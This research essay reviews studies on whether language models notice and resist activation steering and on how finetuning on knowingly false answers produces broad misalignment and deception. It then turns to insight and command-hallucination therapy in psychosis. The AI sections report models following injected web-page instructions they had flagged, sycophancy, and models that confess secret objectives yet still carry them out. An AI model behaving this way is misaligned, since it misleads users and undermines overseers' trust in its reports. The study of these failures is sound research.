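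Even if reading its own text is enough to make a model start over, the model might also be able to detect the interference itself. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in October 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they detected one. To make the "thought" for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about bread and subtracted its average activations for other words.

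A response counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word. If it wrote the word first, it could have worked out the answer from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

In one failure, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. In another, with "amphitheaters" injected at a later layer, it denied the injection, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and changed its answer. That last response looks much like the restarts McKenzie and colleagues described.

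Later work found that detecting an injection and naming it are largely separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on two very large open models. At the best layer for each measure, a Qwen model reported 53.9% of injections but named the right concept in only 13.9% of trials. Of the wrong concepts it named, 74.8% were "apple". In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a smaller Qwen model that also processes images reported 61% of injected concepts and named 3.3%. Such models have some signal that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is.

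The signal may not be specific to interference with activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt instead told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported these trials as injections. When "the prompt was manipulated" was added as a possible answer, the models still couldn't reliably tell prompt manipulation from injection. They may be responding to anything irregular. That could still be useful against an unusual disturbance, but if an assistant always writes that Sydney is the capital, the sentence may not be irregular for it.

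A model can also detect more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a Qwen model usually denied injections although its activations showed clear signs that it had detected them. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the direction associated with refusal from a Gemma model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore also suppress accurate reports.

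Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, traced part of the process in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model which one. One small group of attention heads, the components that move information between words, influenced whether the model reported any change, and another helped select the position. When the researchers reset the first group to its normal state, the model tended to answer "none" even if the second group still carried information about the position. This is a small know-act gap whose location in the model is partly known.

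### Detection without resistance

Training a model to detect injected concepts may not help it resist them. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven models to report injected concepts, and the best model detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. They then steered five of the models towards specific wrong answers on 150 factual questions, which is closer to known-false content than body positions are. All five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before it. The smallest increase was from 24.2% to 28.6%, and the largest, in a Gemma model, was from 14.1% to 39.6%.

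These results don't establish that detecting steering makes a model easier to steer. Under the strongest steering, the untrained models often wrote nonsense, which counted as avoiding the wrong answer. For one Qwen model, 55% of responses were incoherent at that strength. The training also caused general damage, cutting the Gemma model's score on school arithmetic from 82.8% to 13.0%. But learning to detect injections clearly didn't protect the models. Rivera and Africa suggest that the signal affects the model's report but not the computation that produces its answer.

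Current models have the same problem with disturbances that arrive as text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages containing malicious instructions. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed the instructions, the same model had flagged the attack in a separate test.

### How far 3.8% is from reliable restraint

The 3.8% is a share of all steered answers, including some that needed no correction. First attempts averaged 26 out of 100, and most were either largely on topic or completely derailed. If three in ten were already fine, the model improved about 5% of the rest. Even that estimate is generous in one respect, because any rise in score counts as an improvement, even if the answer is still poor.

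The figure also excludes answers that return to the question without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to find them, but a human rater gave its highest-scoring cases an average of only 3.3 out of 10 for recovery, so the researchers based none of their main figures on it. Models may also resist in ways that never show up as a recovery. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers push disturbed activations back towards their natural states. McKenzie and colleagues chose disturbances strong enough to overcome most resistance of this kind, and weaker ones would derail fewer answers. The 3.8% therefore measures explicit recovery after a strong disturbance has mostly succeeded, and is little guide to how often milder ones succeed.

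It is far from reliable in that situation. Even when instructed to monitor itself, the model failed about 85% of the time to improve its answer by restarting. An operator would need a success rate closer to 85%.

Timing is another problem, because a restart comes after the model has written the unwanted text. In a chat, the user sees the mistake and then the correction, but an agent may already have acted. If the travel assistant submits the form and then writes "Wait, that's not right", the application will still go to Sydney.

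It would make more sense to check a draft before sending it, preferably with an undisturbed model, since corrections succeeded about 95% of the time once the steering was off. If the disturbance is steering, the same model can do the check with the steering turned off. But the Sydney error is in the assistant's weights, so every copy has it, and the check would have to come from a separate question about the capital, an outside source or a different model.

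## Side effects of training a model to assert what it disbelieves

If the travel assistant keeps writing that Sydney is the capital but sends every application to Canberra, the applications are fine. But training that rewards the false sentence could still do harm by changing how the assistant behaves on subjects unrelated to Australia, as training on bad medical advice does in emergent misalignment.

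### Wrong answers of increasing absurdity

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this in *Knowingly Wrong* with harmless false content. They told Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports incorrectly, then had it rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. Another model rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In an example from a smaller Qwen model, the lowest-level answer placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the highest-level answer had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They deleted the instruction to be wrong, so the training data contained only questions and answers. They then finetuned one copy of the model on each level and a control copy on correct answers.

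The finetuned models then answered unrelated questions from two sets. The Betley questions, named after the lead author of the first study of emergent misalignment, include "How do I make a quick buck?" The second set comes from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. The models' general knowledge declined very little. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions.

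The 4% means little by itself. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports rates of 5.9% and 4.5% on eight Betley questions after finetuning on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences. Many kinds of unusual training data may produce rates of a few percent, but a rise to 60% needs another explanation.

The side effects may come from the model's disbelief or from the absurdity of what it is trained to say. A model presumably knows that the Eiffel Tower is not in Madrid about as well as it knows that the tower is not afloat, but only the claim that it is afloat reads as if the writer had stopped trying. More blatant errors don't always do more damage. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects and found that subtly wrong advice misaligned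 it slightly more than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because models trained on the obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd replies, which the grader counted as incoherent. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports the same ordering when very little of the training data was correct.

### One false fact, taught in two ways

The second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often finetune models on facts that have changed. A true update can contradict what a model learned earlier, just as a falsehood can. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney, an assistant trained to say so might name Sydney while still representing Canberra as the capital.

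The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model firmly held, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016. For each fact they wrote 120 questions, some of which touched on it only indirectly. One asked whether a phone plan's EU roaming would work on a trip from London to Paris. The model then wrote false answers under two kinds of instruction:

- The "instructed-false" version told it to answer incorrectly, on the basis that Remain had won, and never to acknowledge that this was false.
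- The "immersive-false" version described a world in which Remain had won, including what happened afterwards, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

Before finetuning, the researchers again deleted the instructions that told a model what to assert, so the training data contained only the answers it had written in response.

To measure how much of the original belief was left, they applied a truth probe to matched true and false statements about each fact:

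surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated text. A large positive value means the model still represents the true version as true, and a negative value means the false version has replaced it.

Every instructed-false model asserted its false fact, but the models that kept more belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. The 0.96 appears to exclude the Pluto model, which was more misaligned than its remaining belief in the truth would predict. With only a dozen facts, the 0.77 is compatible with a true correlation from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

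The immersive version did less damage than the instructed version for 11 of the 12 facts on the AISI questions, and the two tied on the other, about mitochondria. On the Betley questions, the immersive version did less damage for all 12. The gap was widest for textbook facts, such as the largest ocean, and almost vanished for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. Most of the immersive models had negative surviving belief, so they had largely accepted the false fact. Even at the same level of surviving belief, they were less misaligned than the instructed models, so something besides belief must matter too.

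Screening the data for harmful content would have revealed little. On the seven facts that the researchers screened, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false dataset, and GPT-4o, judging harm, flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. Testing the model after training could reveal the problem, because the misalignment appeared in its answers to ordinary questions.

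### Is disbelief the cause?

The two versions of each fact differ in more than what they lead the model to believe. A classifier that only counted words told their answers apart with 89% accuracy, but only 60% on a fact it had not seen. The researchers also measured eight character traits in the data, using directions in the original model's activations. Sycophancy was the only trait clearly stronger in the instructed version for all seven facts they checked. The researchers suggest this may come from the instruction never to qualify the claim. A model trained on text written under instructions to mislead might therefore pick up bad habits, whatever it believes about the fact.

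The probe readings also conflict. In the single-fact experiment, the probe still separated truth from falsehood most clearly in the most misaligned models. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the probe separated the trained answers from the truth less clearly as the answers got worse, so by that measure the most misaligned models retained the least belief in the truth. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that those models still preferred the true answers in multiple-choice questions. They use "internal inconsistency" to mean any disagreement among a model's written answers, its multiple-choice answers and the probe readings, and propose that this inconsistency causes the misalignment. This explanation fits both results, but the definition is so broad that the explanation is hard to prove wrong.

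The misalignment itself may have distorted the probe's readings. Sturgeon and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 between a Llama model's truth directions before and after emergent misalignment, compared with about 0.97 after training on in-character answers. A low reading in a badly misaligned model might therefore be an effect of the misalignment rather than evidence of what the model believes.

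### A similar test with little effect

In another experiment, the effects of training on falsehoods hardly spread. Researchers had Qwen 2.5 32B infer the gender of each blog post's author, argue for its conclusion and commit to an answer. It got about 29% of 400 posts wrong. They finetuned copies of the model on its wrong responses and on its right ones. They also reversed only the final answer in the 284 right responses, so that, for example, reasoning that pointed to a woman ended with the answer "male".

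They then asked the models 90 questions on subjects that China censors, and counted how often the answers adopted the Communist Party's framing or deflected. Models trained on false answers were no more likely to do either than models trained on true ones. The result was the same with a Gemma model.

Perhaps the model never represented those answers as false. For the hardest case, the researchers sampled 16 responses per post and kept 34 that argued persuasively for the wrong gender. A probe applied before the model began reasoning identified the right gender 74% of the time. Training on these answers made the model adopt the Party's framing more often, which no other set of false answers had done. It didn't make the model more likely to lie under pressure in a separate test, but the researchers did not run all their other tests on this model. Telling the model to play a deceiver had no consistent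 effect.

| | Five levels of wrongness | Single false facts | Blog posts, hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training material | 1,672 questions per level | 120 questions per fact | 34 answers |
| Sign of disbelief before training | Model preferred the true answer, more so at higher levels | Probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.75 | Probe recovered the truth 74% of the time |
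| How the falsehood came about | Order to be wrong, later deleted | Order to be wrong or a coherent false world, later deleted | Persuasive reasoning towards a wrong answer |
| Outcome measured | Misaligned answers to open questions | Misaligned answers to open questions | Political framing, lying under pressure |

Thirty-four answers may be too few to change a model of that size much. Sample size is not the whole explanation, because the 284 reversed answers had no more effect than the originals. However, the model had less reason to disbelieve those 284 answers.

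The difference in how strongly the model disbelieves what it says seems more important. Guessing would get the gender right half the time, and the probe was wrong about roughly nine of the 34 authors, so a model can hardly be as sure of a stranger's gender as it is of simple arithmetic. If the pattern in *Knowingly Wrong* holds, disbelief this weak should cause little misalignment, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that a gap between what a model represents and what it says is not enough to make it broadly dishonest, although flatly contradicting something it firmly believes might be.

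Framing could also contribute. A persuasive argument for the wrong gender looks like an honest mistake, so a model trained on it may not learn that it is a model that says false things. A bare statement that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico is harder to interpret as an honest mistake.

Studies that use different outcome measures cannot be compared directly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, finetuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Scores on eight Betley questions tracked the overall amount of misalignment well, but explained only 28% of the variation in deception. After training on one set of wrong mathematics solutions, the models' average score on those questions was 0.00, although deception had risen by 31% of the maximum possible increase. An experiment can therefore miss dishonesty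 if it relies on the Betley questions, or other kinds of harm if it tests only for dishonesty.

The 0.00 also suggests that training a model on bad mathematics won't always produce 60% misalignment. Domingues and colleagues used a fifth of the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. One of their models, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any measure, possibly because their finetuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. *Knowingly Wrong* gives good evidence that harmless-looking falsehoods can misalign some models, and weaker evidence that disbelief is the reason.

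### The dilemma

If disbelief causes the misalignment, a developer whose assistant has to learn a false or disputed claim faces a dilemma. An assistant that says "Sydney" but still represents Canberra as the capital can use that knowledge when deciding whether to fill in the form. But that is the state in which *Knowingly Wrong* found the most misalignment. Teaching the claim as part of a coherent world should cause less misalignment, but the assistant may then sincerely answer "Sydney" in the separate chat too, as Slocum and colleagues' Kansas model did with its false election result. If so, it would have no reason of its own to decline to fill in the form.

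The second half of the dilemma is partly an extrapolation, because Villegas-Suarez and colleagues finetuned on questions and answers and did not try synthetic document finetuning, which implants the deepest beliefs. That method may also have side effects. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* reports that after finetuning on a false claim about baking, true and false statements in general became harder to separate in a model's activations. Neutral training data did not have this effect.

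Leaving the reason for the falsehood in the training data may prevent most of the resulting misalignment, but the model can still become misaligned when that reason appears in a prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers and kept the instruction to give them. The model showed no misalignment under a similar instruction or an opposite one. Under the exact instruction used in training, 11.6% of its answers to the Betley questions were misaligned, even though that instruction required it to be truthful and helpful about everything except trivia. The figure was 21.6% when the wrong answers came from a different model. In a related test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

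Limiting the claim to prompts that contain a tag, as Sutradhar and Roger did, would not resolve the dilemma, because the model would still lose its grounds for declining when it works with the claim.

### Assertion and restraint

In both sets of experiments, every false example teaches the model to commit to a wrong answer, and Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed single-fact answers that hinted at doubt. Neither set trains a model to retain a falsehood without acting on it, as the travel assistant would have to do. Training in that restraint might avoid or even counteract the damage if the damage comes from learning to assert falsehoods with confidence, but it would leave the cause in place if the damage comes from the contradiction itself.

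In the closest existing work, *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 to give some false answers and admit them when asked. The model became far more willing to confess secret objectives but no less likely to carry them out. A direct test would put the Sydney sentence into the assistant's context each time, train the assistant only on what it then does with the form, and reward it for writing Canberra or asking the user. Researchers could then ask it the Betley questions and run separate tests for deception.

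## Insight without remission in psychosis

Few researchers have tried to train a model to keep a falsehood without acting on it, but psychiatrists have long known patients who recognise a voice as a hallucination and still hear it. In psychosis, a person loses touch with shared reality in some respects, usually through hallucinations (perceptions of things that aren't there) or delusions (false beliefs that withstand almost any evidence against them). Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, severe mood disorders and several other conditions.

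Psychiatrists rate symptoms separately from the patient's view of them. Insight is a patient's recognition that they are ill and that particular experiences are symptoms. Under widely used criteria from 2005, a patient is in remission when each of eight core symptoms, including delusions and hallucinations, has rated no higher than 3 on a scale from 1 to 7 for six months. A person who occasionally hears a voice can therefore be in remission.

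### Three parts of insight

Psychiatrists used to treat insight as something a patient either had or lacked. *Insight and psychosis* (David, 1990) divided it into three overlapping parts: awareness of having a mental illness, the ability to relabel unusual experiences as symptoms, and acceptance of treatment.

A patient can have one part of insight without the others. Some people know that their voices aren't real but blame them on lack of sleep and don't consider themselves ill. Others feel ill because they believe that someone is poisoning them, but don't recognize that belief as a delusion. Some people with long-standing schizophrenia take medication without agreeing that they are ill or that their voices are hallucinations.

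David's interview gives up to 4 points for accepting treatment, 6 for awareness of illness and 4 for relabelling. For relabelling, the interviewer asks whether the patient thinks the voice is not really there, and how the patient explains it. "Part of my illness" scores 2 points, stress or tiredness scores 1, and an outside force scores 0. Very different patients can get the same total. A patient who accepts medication and sometimes asks for it, but believes the voices are real, can score 3. A patient who refuses medication and denies being ill, but knows the voices aren't real and blames tiredness, can also score 3.

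People who see that they need treatment don't reliably take it. David describes a 1979 study in which Lin and colleagues asked 100 people with chronic schizophrenia whether they had to be in hospital, see a psychiatrist or see a doctor. Of the 31 who said yes to at least one question, 14 (45%) took their medication as prescribed, compared with 12 of the other 69 (17%).

Critics say that "insight" just means agreeing with the doctor. In a 2019 review also titled *Insight and psychosis*, David replies that a patient's family, and others who have had the same condition, may also see that the patient is unwell. He wants clinicians to examine a patient's reasons instead of just declaring that insight is lacking. A patient's agreement can be superficial. David's earlier paper describes a woman with bipolar disorder who attributed her illness sometimes to her "ego boundaries" and sometimes to a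 chemical imbalance, repeating explanations she had heard from others. He therefore added a less leading question to his interview: "How do you feel when people don't believe you?" Answers range from "they're lying" to "that's when I know I'm sick". In a pilot study of 18 patients, scores on this question correlated at 0.68 with three psychiatrists' joint rating of insight.

### Doubting one's own conclusions

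The Beck Cognitive Insight Scale, which the psychiatrist Aaron Beck and colleagues published in 2004, measures how readily people question their own judgments. Respondents rate their agreement with 15 statements from 0 to 3. The examples below are paraphrases.

| Subscale | Statements | Highest score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflectiveness | 9 | 27 | Things I took to be real might have been imagined |
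| Self-certainty | 6 | 18 | My feeling that something is true is proof enough |

*Cognitive Insight in First-Episode Psychosis* uses separate scores for self-reflectiveness and self-certainty, along with an overall index that subtracts the second from the first. But *Measuring cognitive insight in schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* found that the two subscales measure independent things. Someone might readily admit past mistakes and still be certain about a present belief.

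People without an illness can also complete most of the scale, so it is useful for studying ordinary self-doubt. However, David's review reports that its scores correlate only weakly with insight into illness. Evidently, a person who habitually questions their conclusions may still not question a particular voice.

### Insight and remission in the same patients

*Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) analysed OPTiMiSE, a trial in which people in the first two years of a psychotic illness took the antipsychotic amisulpride for four weeks. Clinicians rated insight with a single item, which the researchers reversed so that 7 was best. They used the usual severity limits for remission but dropped the six-month requirement.

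At week 4, the 249 patients in remission had an average insight score of 5.5 (standard deviation 1.2), and the other 122 averaged 4.4 (standard deviation 1.3). The groups' scores overlap widely. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, about one in five patients who were not in remission had better insight than the average patient who was. The insight score would have an AUROC of about 0.73 as a test for remission.

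*Can Insight Lead to Remission* (Olsson-Tall, Hjärthag and colleagues, 2018) shows the overlap more directly. The study assessed recognition of symptoms and recognition of the illness separately in 289 people with schizophrenia.

| | Recognised their symptoms | Recognised their illness |
|---|---|---|
| In remission | 59.0% | 61.9% |
| Not in remission | 30.5% | 31.8% |

Insight was about twice as common among people in remission as among those with more severe symptoms. But nearly a third of the more severe group recognised their symptoms as symptoms, and 41% of those in remission did not.

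The relationship between insight and symptom severity may also depend on the symptom. In *Decreased insight, but not self-stigma or belief about medicine*, Beainy, Haddad and colleagues (2023) studied 82 people with schizophrenia who had lived in a Lebanese psychiatric hospital for an average of 17.6 years. Each additional point on a 12-point insight scale was associated with delusions that were 0.89 points less severe, after adjustment for drug dose and other factors. Better insight was associated with more severe hallucinations, but this association was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

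Part of the result for delusions follows from how the researchers measured them. One of the six items on the delusion scale rates conviction, and a person who recognises a belief as a symptom will usually be less convinced of it. With a sample of this size, the result for hallucinations is too uncertain to rule out a relationship. There also seems to be a problem with the data, because the highest reported delusion score is 33 but the scale's stated maximum is 24.

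Other research also suggests that symptom severity accounts for little of the variation in insight. *Poor insight and self-disorders in schizophrenia* (Nilsson, Nordgaard and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which the severity of positive symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, accounted for only 6.3% of the variation in insight. In the study's own sample of 67 patients, those with good and impaired insight did not differ significantly in positive symptoms. But the study excluded people with severe psychosis, who might have made a relationship easier to see.

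### What comes first

Olsson-Tall et al. and Beainy et al. assessed each patient at one point in time. Such cross-sectional data can show that insight and remission sometimes occur separately, but not whether one produces the other. Insight might lead people to accept treatment that reduces their symptoms, or fading symptoms might be easier to recognise as illness. A third factor, such as a milder form of the illness, could improve both.

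OPTiMiSE measured patients twice, but its results don't show whether insight or symptoms usually change first. Each extra point of insight at the start was associated with roughly double the odds of remission at week 4 (an odds ratio of 2.04), and so was each point of improvement (2.05). Starting insight plus improvement equals insight at week 4, so with nearly equal odds ratios, the analysis mostly repeats the finding that patients with better insight at week 4 were more likely to be in remission then. Whether they had started with good insight or gained it during treatment made almost no difference. More frequent measurements could show which usually changes first.

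The ratings may also have influenced each other. The same clinician-rated scale covered both insight and symptoms, and the raters knew how patients were doing. A patient might have received a higher insight score because they seemed much better. *Removing Compliance* also criticizes the insight item because its two worst levels differ in whether the patient accepts treatment, with the second-worst covering patients who deny ever having been ill but still comply.

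The direction of cause matters to patients because recognising an illness can be painful. At the start of OPTiMiSE, patients with better insight had slightly more depressive symptoms (a correlation of 0.16) and slightly more suicidal thoughts or behaviour (0.10). By week 4, neither correlation was statistically significant, and patients whose insight had improved were no more depressed than the others after adjustment. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues suggest that low mood may lead people to report more problems, including mental illness. Four weeks is too short to show how people feel after years of knowing they are ill.

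### Double bookkeeping

Patients' statements about a delusion may not show what it still means to them. Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the concept of schizophrenia, noticed that many patients lived in a delusional reality and an ordinary one at the same time. He called this double bookkeeping. *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum* (Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen, 2020) describes his case of a professor who left hospital after apparently correcting his delusions, then dedicated his latest scientific treatises to his delusional mistress. A psychiatrist who relied on the professor's statements would have credited him with insight. Similarly, someone who relied on a separate chat would find no fault in an assistant that answers "Canberra" there but files in Sydney.

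Parnas and colleagues describe a similar discrepancy in a woman whose schizophrenia was in remission. In a teaching interview, she said she no longer had strange ideas. Her first psychotic episode had begun with a feeling that her telephone was bugged, and the supervisor asked why it had been bugged. She replied that she still wondered why. She had stopped reporting delusions, but she still believed the original one.

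People can also hold a delusion without acting on it. One hospital patient said the nurses were trying to poison him, but gladly ate the food they served. Another said CIA agents had surrounded the hospital to kill him, then went out and bought an ice cream at a kiosk. According to Parnas and colleagues, people with schizophrenia who are not acutely ill rarely act on delusions that come to them as sudden revelations.

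They argue that being certain of such a delusion is more like being certain of one's own pain than like holding an ordinary belief about the public world, so evidence about nurses or secret agents neither supports nor refutes the delusion. Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas (2023) interviewed 25 patients for *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, and 24 described living in two realities. One said she saw visions and heard voices but knew other people could not, and could easily keep the two worlds apart. Another still felt deep down that their frontal lobes were made of starlight, though they no longer thought this made sense.

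Some of the cases have simpler explanations. Bleuler remarked that patients who claimed to be emperors or popes did quite ordinary work, but they had few opportunities to act like emperors or popes in an institution. A patient may eat suspect food because there is nothing else to eat, and schizophrenia often reduces people's general motivation. The trip for ice cream is better evidence because the man could have stayed inside, though his conviction may have been weaker that day. David notes that conviction can vary, and that some people go through a phase of "double awareness" while recovering.

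The interviews also can't show how common double bookkeeping is. Stephensen and colleagues recruited people who could tolerate long conversations and excluded anyone who was acutely ill. They designed the interview around the idea of two realities and had no comparison group, so their claim that the phenomenon is specific to schizophrenia needs other evidence.

People with delusional disorder have lasting delusions but few or no hallucinations, and otherwise function fairly normally. In *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026) read the case histories that early psychiatrists used to define the condition and rarely found double bookkeeping. The patients kept looking for proof in the shared world and tried to convince others. The psychiatrists may have chosen especially clear cases, so the contrast with schizophrenia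 is probably less sharp in practice.

Parnas and colleagues illustrate the difference with two cases. A woman with delusional disorder believed that her tap water was toxic. She went repeatedly to her doctor, wrote to the authorities and came to suspect the mayor of conspiracy. A patient with schizophrenia who had a similar belief did not report it to any authority, and stored water in containers in "fresh air" before drinking it. Both acted on the belief, but only the woman with delusional disorder treated it as a public matter that inspectors could investigate.

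The strength of a conviction is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do about it. Many of the patients Stephensen and colleagues interviewed also said that the two realities collided when they were acutely ill, and Parnas and colleagues warn that people may then act on their delusions. Someone who has ignored a delusion for months may still act on it in a crisis.

### Hallucinations with preserved insight

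In some conditions, such as Charles Bonnet syndrome, people usually know that their hallucinations aren't real. People with this syndrome have lost much of their sight and see images such as patterns, faces or small figures in costume. A realistic image may fool them at first, but they can reach out to touch it or ask whether anyone else sees it, and their sight loss gives them an explanation other than mental illness.

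Some psychiatrists use the term "pseudo-hallucinations" for false perceptions that a person knows to be unreal. David left these out of his analysis of insight, and his interview would be a poor measure of insight in people who have them. Someone with Charles Bonnet syndrome has no mental illness to acknowledge and may need no treatment for the images, so they could score low even if they understood the images perfectly. Only the interview's questions about relabelling would be useful.

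People with schizophrenia can be just as clear that a voice has no speaker. One patient quoted by Parnas and colleagues knew that no man was standing there and that it was all in their head, but added, "to me it is my reality". Parnas and colleagues suggest that such voices are hard to dismiss because they arise among a person's most private thoughts, where there is nothing to touch. Nilsson and colleagues note that a patient may agree that a hallucination is unreal, and take medication for it, while remaining convinced that it comes from another dimension. Such a patient could score well on much of David's interview.

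People who fully recognise that a belief or perception is false may still act on it. Many people with obsessive–compulsive disorder know that their hands are clean and wash them again anyway. *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* traces the term "intellectual insight", which means recognising an illness without necessarily changing one's behaviour, to a 1967 paper. Unlike the silent images in Charles Bonnet syndrome, voices in psychosis sometimes give orders, and a person who knows that a voice is a hallucination may still find it hard to disobey.

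## Therapies that reduce acting on voices without removing them

Command hallucinations are voices that tell a person to do something. *Clinical Correlates of Compliance, Appeasement and Resistance in Command Hallucinations* (Medas and Georgiades, 2026) cites a study in which 48% of people with such voices fully carried out a command, 31% did something milder to placate the voice, and 21% resisted. Drugs often fail to stop the voices, so some psychologists have tried to reduce harmful compliance while the voices continue. Harmful compliance means acting on a voice's command in a way that harms oneself or others.

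### Disputing the voice's power

The main test of this approach is a British trial, reported in *Cognitive behaviour therapy to prevent harmful compliance with command hallucinations (COMMAND)* (Birchwood, Michail and colleagues, 2014). The therapy is based on the theory that people obey or placate a voice when they believe it means them harm and can carry out its threats. It therefore targets four beliefs: that the voice has absolute power, that it will punish disobedience severely, that it belongs to someone such as the Devil, and that it speaks for a reason, such as to punish a past misdeed.

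The therapist and patient examine the evidence for these beliefs together. They might ask whether the voice has ever correctly predicted the future or carried out a threat, and whether the patient really has no control over it. The therapist does not try to silence the voice. The trial's protocol, *A multi-centre, randomised controlled trial of cognitive therapy to prevent harmful compliance* (Birchwood, Peters and colleagues, 2011), predicted that patients would comply less because they saw the voice as less powerful, and would be less distressed and depressed. It predicted no change in how often the voices occurred.

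The researchers recruited 197 people in Birmingham, Leicester, London and Manchester. All had heard harmful commands for at least six months, and in the previous nine months had acted on them or tried to placate the voice. The most common commands were to harm themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 98 people to nine months of therapy plus their usual care, and 99 to usual care alone. Those in the therapy group attended an average of 19 one-hour sessions. Usual care was fairly intensive, and for most participants included a psychiatrist, a community nurse and antipsychotic drugs.

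Assessors who did not know a participant's group rated compliance on a five-level scale, from none to full compliance with at least one severe command. They interviewed the participant and, where possible, someone who knew them, such as a carer, and searched the care records. If the accounts differed, they recorded the more serious one. The main outcome was whether the participant had fully complied at any time in the previous nine months.

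| Period | Therapy plus usual care | Usual care alone | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 9, during therapy | 41 of 85 (48%) | 49 of 89 (55%) | 0.74 (0.40 to 1.39) |
| Months 9 to 18, after therapy | 22 of 79 (28%) | 39 of 85 (46%) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.88) |
| Both periods combined | | | 0.57 (0.33 to 0.98) |

In the second period, 22 people in the therapy group complied and 57 did not, so the odds of complying were 0.39. The odds in the other group were 0.85, which gives an odds ratio of about 0.45. One fewer person complied for every five or six who had the therapy.

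The difference during the first nine months was not statistically significant. Birchwood and colleagues suggest that the therapy needed time to work, which is plausible for treatment spread over nine months. But the difference between the two periods was not significant either (p = 0.091), so the trial does not establish a delay. The combined estimate is a safer summary and favours the therapy, but its confidence interval runs from a large benefit to almost none.

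### The fall in both groups

At the start of the trial, 84% of participants had fully complied with a severe command in the previous nine months. With usual care alone, that figure fell to 46% by the second follow-up period. Birchwood and colleagues think they recruited people when their compliance and distress were at their worst, and such people tend to improve regardless of treatment. Without a comparison group, readers would have credited the therapy with the whole fall from 84% to 28%, although a fall about two thirds as large occurred with usual care alone.

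The voices also eased in both groups.

| Average score (possible range) | Therapy: start | Therapy: 18 months | Usual care: start | Usual care: 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of voices (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.39 | 2.91 | 2.23 |
| Severity of hallucinations (1–7) | 5.21 | 4.42 | 5.34 | 4.28 |
| Distress about voices (0–4) | 3.22 | 2.60 | 3.22 | 2.70 |
| Power of the voice relative to the hearer (7–35) | 26.5 | 22.4 | 27.4 | 23.4 |

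People who had the therapy heard voices about as often at 18 months as people who had not, but fewer of them obeyed the voices. This is the trial's most important result about restraint, because less frequent voices can't explain the difference in compliance. Contrary to the prediction in the protocol, the therapy did not reduce distress or depression more than usual care did, and many participants were still depressed and troubled by their voices when it ended.

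The scores for perceived power fit the theory less well. Across both follow-ups, the therapy lowered them by an estimated 1.8 points more than usual care did (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 3.5), on a scale that spans 28 points. Over 18 months, perceived power fell by 4.2 points in the therapy group and 3.9 in the usual-care group, although Birchwood and colleagues describe it as fairly unchanged in the usual-care group. The therapy had no significant effect on a second questionnaire, which measures belief that the voice is all-powerful.

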